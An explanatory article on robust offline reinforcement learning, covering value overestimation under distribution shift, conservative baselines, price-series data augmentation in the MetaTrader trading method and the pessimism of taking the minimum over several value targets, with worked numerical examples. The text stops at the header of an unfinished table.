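# Robust offline reinforcement learning under distribution shift: worst-case value estimates and bilevel updates

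## Offline reinforcement learning and why its value estimates fail under distribution shift

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions that collects as much reward as possible. The program ordinarily learns by trial and error, acting, observing the results and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns only from a fixed dataset of past decisions and their results, with no new interaction. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give medical treatment as an example. Letting a partially trained program treat patients would be unacceptable, but the treatment histories of real patients already exist. Stock trading is similar, since past prices are plentiful and mistakes with real money are expensive.

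A policy that looks excellent on recorded data often performs badly in use. The usual cause is distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the conditions in which the policy is later used. Much of the poor performance comes from the program's value estimates, which predict how much reward will follow each decision and tend to be too high where data are sparse. To limit this problem, some robust offline methods train on the lowest of several value estimates, and others check each trial update on different data before permanently changing the model.

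### States, actions and Q-values

At each time step, the agent (the program that makes the decisions) takes an action $a$ in the environment's current state $s$. It receives a reward $r$, and the environment moves to the next state $s'$. The record $(s,a,r,s')$ is called a transition, and an offline dataset is a collection of transitions. In stock trading, the state might include recent prices and current holdings, the action might be the number of shares to buy or sell, and the reward might be the day's return on the portfolio. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

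The aim, as Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it, is to choose the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. Most methods also apply a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that a reward $t$ steps ahead counts only $\gamma^t$ as much as a reward now. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. The Q-value of an action is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking that action and following the policy from then on:

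$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big].$$

Splitting off the first reward gives the Bellman equation, $Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[\,r+\gamma Q^\pi(s',a')\,]$, where $a'$ is the action that the policy takes in the next state. The equation matters in practice because it allows learning from single transitions, without waiting to see how the whole future turns out. A neural network $Q_\phi$ with parameters $\phi$, the critic, estimates the Q-values. Training moves its output for each recorded pair $(s,a)$ towards the temporal-difference target, or TD target,

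$$y=r+\gamma\,Q_{\bar\phi}(s',a'),$$

by reducing the squared error $(Q_\phi(s,a)-y)^2$. The reward in this target comes from the data, but the second term comes from the model's own estimates, a practice called bootstrapping. The parameters $\bar\phi$ belong to the target network, a copy of the critic that follows it slowly: after each step, $\bar\phi\leftarrow\rho\phi+(1-\rho)\bar\phi$ with a small $\rho$. Without the copy, every change to the critic would at once change the critic's own targets, and training easily becomes unstable.

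Q-learning takes $a'$ to be the action with the highest estimated value, so its target is $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\bar\phi}(s',a')$. When actions are continuous quantities, such as forces or numbers of shares, searching for that maximum at every step is impractical. Actor-critic methods therefore train a second network, the actor $\pi_\theta$, to produce actions with high values under the critic.

The actor-critic method that recurs most often in this field is soft actor-critic, or SAC, which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, set out in its current form. Its target is

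$$y=r+\gamma\Big[\min_{k=1,2}Q_{\bar\phi_k}(s',a')-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')\Big],\qquad a'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s').$$

The term $-\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')$, averaged over the policy's actions, is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. The temperature $\lambda$ sets how much this randomness is worth relative to reward. SAC needs five networks: one actor, two critics and a target network for each critic (*SACn*, 2025). It takes the minimum over the two target networks to hold value estimates down. In *Your Offline Policy is Not Trustworthy*, Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2025) use this target value as the starting point for MetaTrader, their stock-trading system.

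### How a maximum over noisy estimates inflates values

A small example shows why value estimates need to be lowered. Suppose an agent moves along an endless line of states, and in each state all three available actions earn a reward of 1 and lead to the next state. With $\gamma=0.9$, the true Q-value of every action is $1/(1-0.9)=10$. Suppose the critic's estimate for each action is wrong by either $+2$ or $-2$, independently and with equal chance. The largest of the three estimates is then 12 unless all three errors are negative, which happens one time in eight. Its average is $\tfrac78\times12+\tfrac18\times8=11.5$, which is too high even though each estimate is right on average.

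Bootstrapping then carries the excess back to earlier states. The Q-learning target for the preceding state averages $1+0.9\times11.5=11.35$, where the true value is 10. The critic fits that target with fresh errors of $\pm2$, so the largest estimate in the preceding state averages 12.85, and the target one state further back averages about 12.57. If this continues, the targets climb towards 23.5, more than twice the true value, although no estimate differs from its training target by more than 2.

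If the errors $\epsilon_a$ in the value estimates average zero, then $\mathbb{E}[\max_a(Q(s,a)+\epsilon_a)]\ge\max_a Q(s,a)$ by Jensen's inequality. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) proves that, under mild conditions, actor-critic methods also overestimate values, even though they contain no explicit maximum, because the actor is trained to increase the critic's estimates, including their errors. In two simulated locomotion tasks, the critic of a standard actor-critic method gave an average estimate over 10,000 states that was clearly higher than the average return of 1,000 actual episodes.

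Their analysis also shows how small errors add up. If each update leaves a residual error $\delta$, so that $Q_\phi(s,a)=r+\gamma\mathbb{E}[Q_\phi(s',a')]-\delta$, then substituting the equation into itself gives

$$Q_\phi(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{\,i-t}(r_i-\delta_i)\Big].$$

The critic learns the discounted sum of rewards minus the discounted sum of all later errors. At $\gamma=0.99$, a constant error of 0.1 per step shifts the estimate by 10.

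Fujimoto and his coauthors proposed the remedy that SAC also uses, which is to train two critics and use the lower value in the target. In the example above, two critics with independent errors would both have to err upwards before an action looked too good. The largest of the three lower values then averages about 10.3, so the excess falls from 1.5 to 0.3. Taking the minimum can make values too low, but Fujimoto and his coauthors consider this less harmful than overestimation because the policy avoids actions with low estimates, so the error tends not to spread. The weak point is the assumption that the errors are independent, since both critics learn from the same data and the same targets and may well err in the same direction on actions missing from the data.

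### Why the error persists offline

When an online agent overestimates an action's value, it tries the action, receives less reward than expected, and lowers its estimate. An offline agent cannot correct its estimate this way because it cannot try the action.

Suppose instead that the dataset contains only the first of the three actions, but in such quantity that the critic's estimate for it is exactly 10. The estimates for the two unrecorded actions still err by $\pm2$. The largest of the three estimates is now 12 unless both errors are negative, in which case it is 10, so its average is $\tfrac34\times12+\tfrac14\times10=11.5$. The exact estimate for the recorded action does not reduce the excess from the earlier example, because the maximum still selects an unrecorded action whenever the critic overrates one.

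Levine and colleagues describe the same mechanism at full scale. The target uses a Q-value for an action drawn from the new policy, but the critic has trained only on actions from the old one, and training steers the new policy towards actions whose value the critic overestimates. In an experiment they reproduce, SAC was trained offline on data from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and the policy's actual return rose at first and then fell sharply as training went on. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall, which suggests that it was not ordinary overfitting, where a model fits the quirks of a small sample, and that collecting more data of the same kind is not a dependable fix.

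### New actions and changed environments

"Distribution shift" can mean either that the learned policy takes actions that are missing from the data or that the environment behaves differently after training.

During training, new actions corrupt the targets, as just described. The states in those targets are harmless at this stage because training evaluates the critic only at recorded states, as Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. During use, however, new actions lead to new states, where the policy is less reliable, and one mistake leads to another. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a known result about policies that learn by copying correct actions. If the copy errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the states it trained on, the best guarantee on the number of mistakes in a task of $H$ steps grows as $H^2\epsilon$.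 If the learner can also collect correct actions for the states its own policy reaches, the guarantee improves to $H\epsilon$. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, these guarantees are 100 mistakes and one mistake, up to a constant factor.

Bad value estimates may not be the main obstacle in offline reinforcement learning. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, varied the amount and quality of data across eight robot-control environments. They found that existing methods often learn near-optimal behaviour on states like those in the data, and that performance is often limited by how well the policy acts in unfamiliar states. A method that improves only the value estimates could therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

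A separate problem arises when the environment changes, as in financial markets, and its transition probabilities or rewards no longer match those that produced the data. Even a policy that copies the recorded behaviour exactly can fail, because the same action in the same state now has different results.

Each problem has its own tradition of remedies. Pessimism, devised for scarce data, lowers a value estimate where the data give it little support, typically by subtracting a penalty that shrinks as the number of relevant records grows. Robust optimisation, devised for changed environments, looks for the policy with the best worst case,

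$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\ V^{\pi,P},$$

where $V^{\pi,P}$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ when the environment follows the transition probabilities $P$, and the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ is a collection of environments close to the estimated one.

A method may need both a pessimistic penalty and a worst-case estimate, because they address different errors. With ten thousand records of buying a certain stock in a calm market, the penalty falls almost to zero. This is appropriate if the market stays calm, but it offers no protection in a crash. A worst case taken around a model estimated from three records protects against departures from that model, but the model itself may be wrong. A wide enough uncertainty set would also cover estimation error, but it would make the method cautious everywhere, even where data are ample.

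Shi and Chi (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, show that simply combining the two devices is not enough. The ordinary value function depends linearly on the transition probabilities, so the effect of sampling error on it is fairly easy to work out. Because the worst-case value depends on them in a highly nonlinear way, with no closed formula, the standard pessimistic penalty no longer measures the right error, and Shi and Chi had to derive a new one.

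How much weight each remedy deserves depends on the problem. Yuan and colleagues describe stock trading as a partial-offline setting. They treat the market part of the state as fixed by the historical data, because one trader's orders hardly affect prices, and they can compute the trader's balance for any order. They can therefore calculate the immediate reward of a trade that nobody made. This eases the problem of new actions for traders too small to move prices, but the critic must still estimate everything after the first day, and the method doesn't address changes in the market.

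### The usual baselines: CQL and IQL

Most work on robust offline learning compares itself with two cautious methods. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method of Kumar and colleagues, adds to the critic's squared error a penalty

$$\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]\big),$$

where $\mu$ is a distribution of actions close to what the current policy prefers and $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset. The penalty pushes Q-values down for the policy's favoured actions and up for recorded ones. With a large enough $\alpha$, the policy's average Q-value in a recorded state is, with high probability, no higher than its true value, although single Q-values may still be too high.

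*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) introduced implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never evaluates the critic at an unrecorded action. IQL fits a state value $V(s)$ to the Q-values of recorded actions, using a squared error that, when the parameter $\tau$ is above 0.5, penalizes $V(s)$ more for being below a Q-value than for being above it. The critic's target becomes $r+\gamma V(s')$. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), $\tau=0.5$ makes $V(s)$ the average Q-value of the recorded actions, and $\tau$ near 1 brings it close to the highest.

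Both methods are conservative about actions, but neither has a term for a changed environment, and their targets use the next state $s'$ just as the dataset recorded it. CQL also becomes less conservative as records accumulate, because the $\alpha$ that its guarantee requires falls towards zero. This is sensible if the only problem is too little data, but it doesn't help when the data are plentiful and out of date.

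MetaTrader computes targets from the recorded next market state and several transformed copies of it, then uses the lowest. It combines this with bilevel optimisation, in which the objective of one optimisation problem depends on the solution of another nested inside it. The nested problem is a trial gradient step on one batch of data, and the outer objective is the loss of the resulting parameters on another batch.

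## Generating transformed data to stand for unseen conditions

Transformed data, also called augmented data, are altered copies of recorded data that stand for conditions the record lacks. For example, prices from a calm decade contain no crash, but a few changes can produce one. But an altered copy may pair an action with a result the action could never have, and the critic would then learn something false.

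### Small perturbations of the state

An early offline method of this kind changed the data very little. Sinha, Mandlekar and Garg (2021), in *S4RL*, worked with simulated robots, whose state is a list of numbers such as joint angles and velocities. They made $k$ slightly perturbed copies $T_1(s),\dots,T_k(s)$ of each state and averaged the critic's outputs over them, both in the prediction and in the TD target:

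$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}Q_\phi(T_i(s),a)\quad\longrightarrow\quad r+\gamma\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}Q_{\bar\phi}(T_i(s'),a').$$

The method used two copies of the next state and averaged their values in the target. If the copies have values of 10.4 and 9.8, the target is 10.1, whereas MetaTrader's rule of taking the minimum would give 9.8. Averaging makes the critic smoother, because neighbouring states have to share similar Q-values and an isolated peak has less influence.

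S4RL keeps the recorded action and reward, so it assumes that the altered state is physically possible for the robot and that the reward there is almost the same as in the original state. Sinha and colleagues tried seven perturbations on top of CQL on 12 locomotion datasets, with scores scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and an expert gets 100. CQL alone averaged 50.0. Shifting the state in the direction that most affects the Q-value raised the average to 61.6, adding Gaussian noise to 60.6, and adding uniform noise to 59.7. Blending the current state with the next one gave 56.7, and random scaling gave 51.6. Swapping two coordinates lowered the average to 47.7, even though the swaps exchanged only quantities of the same type, and setting a random coordinate to zero lowered it to 45.3. Setting a joint velocity to zero, for example, puts the robot in a different physical situation, so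 the recorded reward and next state no longer fit.

The size of the noise matters as much as its type. The main experiments used a standard deviation of 0.0003. In a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, CQL succeeded 77% of the time without added noise, 85% with noise of 0.0001, and 53% with noise of 0.01. In a pushing task, the figures were 12%, 27% and 5%. Perturbations this small can correct a critic that overfits its data, but they can hardly represent a changed environment.

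### What makes an altered transition valid

Corrado and Hanna (2023), in *Understanding when Dynamics-Invariant Data Augmentations Benefit Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Updates*, call a transition $(s,a,r,s')$ valid if the environment could produce it, $p(s'\mid s,a)>0$, and its reward is correct, $r=r(s,a)$. They call an alteration dynamics-invariant if it turns every valid transition into another valid one.

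When an agent moves across an open floor towards a goal, shifting the start and end of a step by the same distance gives another valid step, as long as the reward is recalculated for the new position, because the floor is the same everywhere. In an online version of this task, Corrado and Hanna found that one shifted copy per real transition helped nearly as much as collecting eight times as much real data. *Guided Data Augmentation for Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2023) alters whole segments of a trajectory and likewise requires every step in the altered segment to be possible. This matters for prices because altering one day's price affects both the change from the previous day and the change to the next.

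Requiring altered transitions to be possible is a strict condition for a simulated robot, whose next state follows almost exactly from its current state and action. It rules out very little for a stock, because tomorrow's price could be almost anything. Corrado and Hanna note that when transitions are random, a dynamics-invariant alteration need not preserve their probabilities. A dataset in which a stock crashes every other day could therefore consist entirely of valid transitions. A market model also needs some idea of how likely each change is.

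### Three transformations of a price series

Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *MetaTrader*, treat market data as a mixture of short-term randomness, long-term trends and patterns on several time scales. They designed one transformation for each:

- **Inversion.** On each day, take the 10% of stocks that rose most and turn their growth rates into equal declines. A rise of 6% becomes a fall of 6%.
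- **Reversal.** Run a 64-day sequence, about one quarter of trading, backwards.
- **Downsampling.** Keep every fourth day, so that slow movements happen four times as fast.

The extended version gives the exact rules. After an inverted day, the stock keeps its recorded growth rates, so the new price level carries forward. If fewer than 10% of stocks rise on a day, only those that rose change. Yuan and colleagues alter the opening, high and low prices along with the closing price but leave trading volumes unchanged, whereas under reversal and downsampling the volumes move with the prices. Downsampling takes days 0, 4, 8 and so on up to day 252, so a 64-step sequence covers about a year of trading.

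The table below applies the rules to nine days of an invented stock. It assumes that only the rise on day 2 was among the day's top 10%, and it reverses nine days instead of 64.

| Position | Recorded change | Recorded price | Inverted | Reversed | Every fourth day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 100.0 | 100.0 | 112.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 | +2% | 102.0 | 102.0 | 110.9 | 108.7 |
| 2 | +10% | 112.2 | 91.8 | 110.9 | 112.0 |
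| 3 | −5% | 106.6 | 87.2 | 107.6 | |
| 4 | +2% | 108.7 | 89.0 | 108.7 | |
| 5 | −1% | 107.6 | 88.1 | 106.6 | |
| 6 | +3% | 110.9 | 90.7 | 112.2 | |
| 7 | 0% | 110.9 | 90.7 | 102.0 | |
| 8 | +1% | 112.0 | 91.6 | 100.0 | |

One inversion multiplies every price from day 2 onwards by $0.9/1.1$, which lowers it by about 18% and turns a 12% gain over the whole period into an 8.4% loss. The reversed series ends where the original began, and its sharpest move is a 9.1% fall between positions 6 and 7. The downsampled series rises by the same 12% as the original, but in two steps of 8.7% and 3.0%.

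Yuan and colleagues describe inversion as a short-term disruption, but its effect over a full sequence is much larger. Since the rule inverts a tenth of the stocks each day, the average stock has about six inverted days in 64. If the stock would have gained 5% on each of those days, inversion multiplies its final price by $(0.95/1.05)^6\approx0.55$. The result resembles a long bear market more than a sudden shock. Inversion also gives a day of heavy losses the trading volume of a day of heavy gains. Downsampling also affects volatility. If daily changes are independent, a four-day change is typically twice as large as a one-day change, and an exchange with daily price limits might forbid the largest changes.

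### Calculating the reward of an untried trade

These alterations are usable in trading because of the partial-offline setting, where the agent's orders change its balance but not the market. Yuan and colleagues write the market state as $h_t$ and the balance state, which holds the account balance and the number of shares of each stock, as $z_t$:

$$h_{t+1}\sim P_h(\cdot\mid h_t),\qquad z_{t+1}\sim P_z(\cdot\mid z_t,a_t),\qquad r_t=R(h_t,h_{t+1},z_t,z_{t+1}).$$

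Because the action $a_t$ appears only in the balance transition, the next market state can be replaced without changing what the order did to the account, and the reward can still be calculated with the true accounting rules. Suppose a trader has 10,200 in cash at the end of day 1 in the table, when the stock costs 102, and considers buying 50 shares. Without fees, the order leaves 5,100 in cash and 50 shares. At the recorded next price of 112.2, the portfolio is worth 10,710, a reward of +5%. At the inverted price of 91.8, it is worth 9,690, a reward of −5%. For an order of 100 shares, the rewards are +10% and −10%.

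The same structure appears outside finance. Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2022), in *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*, study problems such as placing virtual machines on a cloud provider's servers, where placing one machine has little direct effect on what customers request next. They assume that the rewards and the agent's part of the transition are known and only the distribution of outside inputs is unknown. They can then replay any policy, even one that takes untried actions, against a recorded series of inputs. *Learning Advantage Function Surrogates via Convex Conjugate Matching* (2026) uses the same split and also assumes that the known transition and cost are differentiable. Training can then directly calculate how a small change in the policy would have changed the cost along a stored history.

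In a sailing example from Sinclair and colleagues, route 1 takes 100 units of time in an east wind and 50 in a west wind, while route 2 takes 1 and 51. A sailor with a record of the wind can replay both routes on every past day, even if every boat took route 1. With an east wind on 49% of days, route 1 averages 74.5 and route 2 averages 26.5. Replay can therefore evaluate new actions, but on its own it assumes that future winds will resemble past ones. Route 1 becomes the better choice if the west wind blows on more than 99% of days, and a sailor can discover this only by considering altered wind records. Transformed data are an attempt to account for such changes in the environment.

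### Why the substitution fails for a robot arm

A robot arm's next state depends directly on its action. Suppose a motor command moves a joint from 30 to 35 degrees, and an augmentation method replaces the next angle with 25 degrees while keeping the command. In the new transition, an upward push moves the arm down, so the critic would learn the value of a movement that the command cannot produce. Choosing a different command to match the new angle would require a model of how the arm moves, which the trader did not need.

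In some robot tasks, part of one transition can be replaced with part of another. Corrado and Hanna describe earlier work by Pitis and colleagues that does this when the parts do not affect each other. For example, an arm's movement from one record could be combined with a distant ball's movement from another, but only until the arm touches the ball.

Yuan and colleagues also propose applying their method to driving. They would treat roads, weather and other vehicles as the action-free part of the state, and the car's own position and speed as the part that depends on its actions. This split is less reliable than in small-scale trading because other drivers react to what the car does. If a car cuts into a lane, the driver behind brakes, and altered traffic data that omits the braking shows the wrong result for the manoeuvre.

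### Whether the altered state could follow the current one

MetaTrader trains on complete transformed sequences and also substitutes transformed next states into its critic's targets. These two uses raise different problems.

In a complete altered sequence, the past prices in each market state come from the same altered series as the price that follows, so the sequence is consistent from one day to the next. In the inverted series, for example, the price falls by 5% on day 3, from 91.8 to 87.2, just as the recorded price did.

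Substituting a next state from the altered series can create an unrealistic price jump, because the current state still comes from the recorded series. With inversion, moving from the recorded price of 102 on day 1 to the inverted next price of 91.8 is a severe but believable 10% fall. Moving from the recorded price of 112.2 on day 2 to the next inverted price of 87.2 is a 22% fall, on a day when the stock actually lost 5%. The extra loss comes from the previous day's inversion, which the current state does not include. With reversal, the mismatch depends on the position in the sequence. In a 64-day sequence, the second entry of the reversed series comes from day 62, so placing it after day 0 skips most of a quarter. These jumps arise if an implementation takes the entry at the same position in the altered series, and it could avoid them by applying only the altered growth rate to the current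 price.

A second mismatch would remain because MetaTrader's market state is a neural network's summary of the previous 64 days. Two consecutive real states share 63 days of history. If the next state comes from a reversed series, its history runs in the opposite order, and no real market could move from the current state to that one in a day. This is especially concerning because the critic learns from the lowest target, and a single impossible copy can set that target. The transformations still raised returns in Yuan and colleagues' trading tests, which suggests that imperfect copies can be useful.

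### Interpolating between close neighbours

A more cautious approach keeps every copy close to real data. *Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation* (Gao, Zhao and Liu, 2026) creates each copy by moving a recorded transition slightly towards a similar one. The temporal version uses the closer of the previous and next states, while the spatial version searches the entire dataset for the nearest state. In both, the distance $d$ between two states is the largest difference in any single coordinate.

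The method then draws a random fraction $\alpha$ between 0 and $\min(d,\beta)$, where $\beta$ starts at 0.2 and shrinks during training. It moves the state, action, reward and next state by that same fraction:

$$x^\star=x+\alpha(\tilde x-x),\qquad x\in\{s,a,r,s'\},$$

where $\tilde x$ is the neighbour's value. If the states are 0.1 apart, $\alpha$ is at most 0.1 and no coordinate of the state moves by more than 0.01. If they are 0.5 apart, the limit is 0.1. Half of each training batch consists of such copies and half of original data.

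If the next state and reward were linear functions of the state and action, interpolation would be exact at any distance. Curvature causes errors that grow quickly with distance. Suppose the true rule is $s'=s^2$. Halfway between states 1 and 1.2, interpolation predicts a next state of 1.22, and the true one is 1.21. Halfway between 1 and 3, it predicts 5, and the true one is 4. Making the distance ten times as large makes the error a hundred times as large.

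Gao and colleagues derive a more general bound. If $P$ describes the original transitions and $P^\star$ those of the altered data, then

$$\|P(\cdot\mid s,a)-P^\star(\cdot\mid s,a)\|\le\|(s',r)-(s'^\star,r^\star)\|+C(\delta_s+\delta_a),$$

where $\delta_s$ and $\delta_a$ are the distances that the state and action moved, and $C$ limits how sharply the altered transitions can change. They call the bound coarse, and it depends on the dynamics being smooth. A walking robot's foot striking the ground is a natural exception, since two almost identical states can have quite different outcomes if only one involves contact.

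They also checked the copies against a physics simulator. They gave it the altered states and actions of a walking robot and compared its results with the interpolated next states and rewards. Both versions of their method had smaller errors than Mixup, which interpolates between randomly chosen transitions, and the spatial version had the smallest.

By this standard, a reversed stock market would be a poor copy because it differs greatly from the conditions that produced the data. MetaTrader deliberately uses such reversed data to prepare for a different market. Interpolation, by contrast, fills gaps in the record on the assumption that the environment stays the same. Checking a copy against the old environment cannot show whether it resembles a future one.

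### Results with little data, noise and attacks

The benefit of interpolation is clearest when data are scarce. Gao and colleagues kept 10% of the data in 12 locomotion datasets and trained ANQ, a recent offline method that restricts the policy to actions near the recorded ones. Its scores totalled 529.6, compared with 849.9 with all the data. Temporal interpolation raised the reduced-data total to 619.7 and spatial interpolation raised it to 620.8, gains of about 17% that recovered a little over a quarter of the loss. Mixup lowered the total to 383.4, which supports the emphasis on close neighbours.

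S4RL scored 525.4, slightly below ANQ alone, but this comparison is less informative because Gao and colleagues ran S4RL with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. That is more than 300 times the value Sinha and colleagues used, and ten times the level that harmed their robot-arm results.

The scores below, from tests on still smaller samples, show how the benefit changes with the amount of data. They are for a one-legged hopping robot trained with TD3+BC, an actor-critic method that penalises actions that differ from the recorded ones.

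| Share of the data | TD3+BC alone | With temporal neighbours | With spatial neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.2 | 19.7 | 22.1 |
| 2% | 34.1 | 48.6 | 53.6 |
| 4% | 42.0 | 50.6 | 57.1 |
| 100% | 59.0 | 58.9 | 59.6 |

With spatial neighbours, 4% of the data was almost as good as the full dataset. Other combinations gained less, and IQL's score on a running robot at 4% fell slightly, from 40.9 to 40.3, with either version. On the full locomotion datasets, total scores rose by less than 2% for each of the four base methods. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their copies add little when the data already cover the task well.

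Temporal and spatial neighbours gave policies modest protection against disturbances during use. Noise of 0.05 in the observed state reduced TD3+BC's score on the running robot from 90.8 to 42.2. With temporal neighbours the score under noise was 42.9, and with spatial neighbours it was 44.6. Gao and colleagues also tested adversarial attacks on IQL, which alter each coordinate of the observed state by up to 0.025 in a direction chosen to harm the policy. IQL scored 86.8 without an attack. Under a milder attack, it scored 50.2 without neighbours, 50.9 with temporal neighbours and 51.4 with spatial neighbours. The most damaging attack, which used the policy's own gradients over 30 steps, made the policy almost useless in all three cases, with scores of 3.8, 6.2 and 9.0.

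Interpolation helped more when the training data contained errors. Gao and colleagues trained CQL on 100,000 transitions from simulated kitchen tasks and added random noise to the next state in a fifth of them. On one of the three datasets, the noise lowered the score of CQL alone from 31.1 to 20.6, but the score of CQL with interpolation between temporal neighbours fell only from 35.5 to 34.6. On the other two, CQL with interpolation lost about as many points as CQL alone but still scored higher. The noise was random and affected only some of the transitions, whereas a lasting change in the environment would shift later transitions systematically.

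## Taking the lowest of several sampled value targets

Transforming the data gives each recorded trading day the next day that actually followed, plus one altered version of that next day for each transformation. MetaTrader calculates a TD target for every version and trains the critic on the lowest. How much this lowers the critic's value estimates depends on the number of versions, and even more on the discount factor, because each lowered target also lowers the targets for earlier days.

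### From one order to one target

Suppose the trader places an order $a$ when the market state is $h$ and the balance state is $z$. Yuan and colleagues then calculate the target in five steps:

1. Apply the order to the account, which gives the same cash and shares for every version of the next day.
2. Combine the new balance with each version of the next market state, which gives the states $s'^{(0)},\dots,s'^{(N)}$. Number 0 is the recorded day, and the other $N$ are altered.
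3. Calculate the reward $r^{(n)}$ for each version, and sample the trader's next action $a'^{(n)}$ from the current policy.
4. Value that action with both target networks, keep the lower value, add the entropy term, discount the result and add the reward.
5. Keep the lowest of the $N+1$ totals.

In one formula, the target is

$$y_{\min}=\min_{n=0,\dots,N}\Big[r^{(n)}+\gamma\Big(\min_{k=1,2}Q_{\bar\phi_k}(s'^{(n)},a'^{(n)})-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(a'^{(n)}\mid s'^{(n)})\Big)\Big].$$

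Yuan and colleagues use $N=3$, so the target is the lowest of four totals. Each total uses the lower of two outputs from the same pair of target networks, which makes the target the lowest of eight numbers.

The example below uses invented rewards and values, a discount factor of 0.9 and no entropy term.

| Next day | Reward | Lower of the two next values | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.920 |
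| Inverted | −0.02 | 0.95 | 0.835 |
| Reversed | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.810 |
| Downsampled | 0.01 | 1.05 | 0.955 |

The worst-case target is 0.81, the mean of the four is 0.88, and the ordinary target, which uses only the recorded day, is 0.92. If the critic's current estimate is 0.85, the ordinary target would raise it and the worst-case target would lower it.

The inverted day has the worst reward but not the lowest target, because its next value is higher than the reversed day's. Taking the lowest reward and the lowest next value separately would give $-0.02+0.9\times0.90=0.79$, which matches none of the four days. The result would be the same if the target for the best day, the downsampled one, were 5. Because the recorded day is always one of the candidates, the worst-case target is never higher than the ordinary target calculated with the same sampled action.

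MetaTrader has two training stages. It uses this target only in the first stage's outer step, which changes the critic permanently. The trial step before it uses SAC's ordinary target, as does the whole second stage, which finetunes the model on recent recorded data.

### Why this is not Monte Carlo estimation

Yuan and colleagues describe the method as Monte Carlo sampling over transformations, and write that a larger $N$ gives more accurate estimates of the expected worst-case payoff. A Monte Carlo estimate normally averages random draws from a known probability distribution. Ten thousand rolls of a die give a better estimate of the average roll than ten do, but the true average is 3.5 either way. The expected lowest roll, however, falls as the number of rolls grows. It is 3.5 with one roll, 2.5 with two and 1.8 with four, and with 100 rolls the lowest is almost certainly 1.

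MetaTrader's altered days are also not random draws, because the three transformations always produce the same three altered days from a given recorded sequence. Only the sampled actions vary. No probability distribution specifies how likely a reversed quarter is compared with an inverted day, so the "expected worst case" has no defined value for the estimate to approach. Yuan and colleagues suggest increasing $N$ by changing the settings of the transformations, for example by inverting a different share of the stocks. This would add more altered days, but the designer would still be choosing them rather than sampling them from a distribution.

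The minimum is therefore a worst case only over the conditions the designer thought of. Inversion changes at most a tenth of the stocks on any day, and the other two transformations only rearrange or combine recorded price movements. None of them can produce a day when every stock falls by 15% unless the record contains a shared movement of about that size, up or down. They also do not represent a trading halt that prevents the trader from selling.

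Even with true random draws, the lowest of four would be a mild worst case. A fifth draw from the same distribution would be lower than the other four one time in five, because each of the five is equally likely to be the lowest.

Guo, Shao and Geng (2022), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, sample from a stated distribution. They train 100 neural networks to predict a simulated robot's next state and treat each as an equally likely description of the environment. For each state and action, they draw $N$ of these models at random, calculate the average next value under each, and use the $k$-th lowest average in the target. Their standard settings are $N=10$ and $k=2$, so they use the second lowest of ten averages.

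Guo and colleagues calculate these averages from 10 sampled next states and 20 sampled actions before ranking the models, which removes most of the sampling noise. MetaTrader ranks totals that each depend on one next state and one action, so an unlucky action can set the target even when the altered market is no worse than the recorded one. If all four next days were identical and only the sampled actions differed, the minimum would still be below the average.

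Drawing new models each time mattered little. When Guo and colleagues instead drew ten models once and kept them throughout training, the scores on three datasets fell from 106.8 to 106.2 for a hopping robot, from 94.2 to 90.1 for a walking one and from 75.6 to 73.1 for a running one. A fixed set of candidates is therefore not a serious weakness in itself. But the ten models were still a random sample from the stated distribution, whereas MetaTrader's three transformations reflect a designer's judgement.

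### More candidates make the target more pessimistic

How far the minimum falls as candidates are added is easiest to calculate when the targets are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, use this approximation for the lowest of $m$ values, which in their case come from $m$ separate Q-networks:

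$$\mathbb{E}[\min]\approx\mu-\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(\frac{m-\pi/8}{m-\pi/4+1}\Big)\,\sigma.$$

Here $\pi$ is the number 3.14…, not the policy, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For MetaTrader, $m=N+1$.

A University of Washington table of ranked normal samples and *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) give more exact values. The latter gives an average distance of 5.015 standard deviations between the highest and lowest of 100 samples. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the lowest is on average half that distance, or about 2.51 standard deviations, below the mean.

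| Number of targets | Average minimum, in standard deviations below the mean | Average percentile of the minimum | Standard deviation of the minimum, in units of $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
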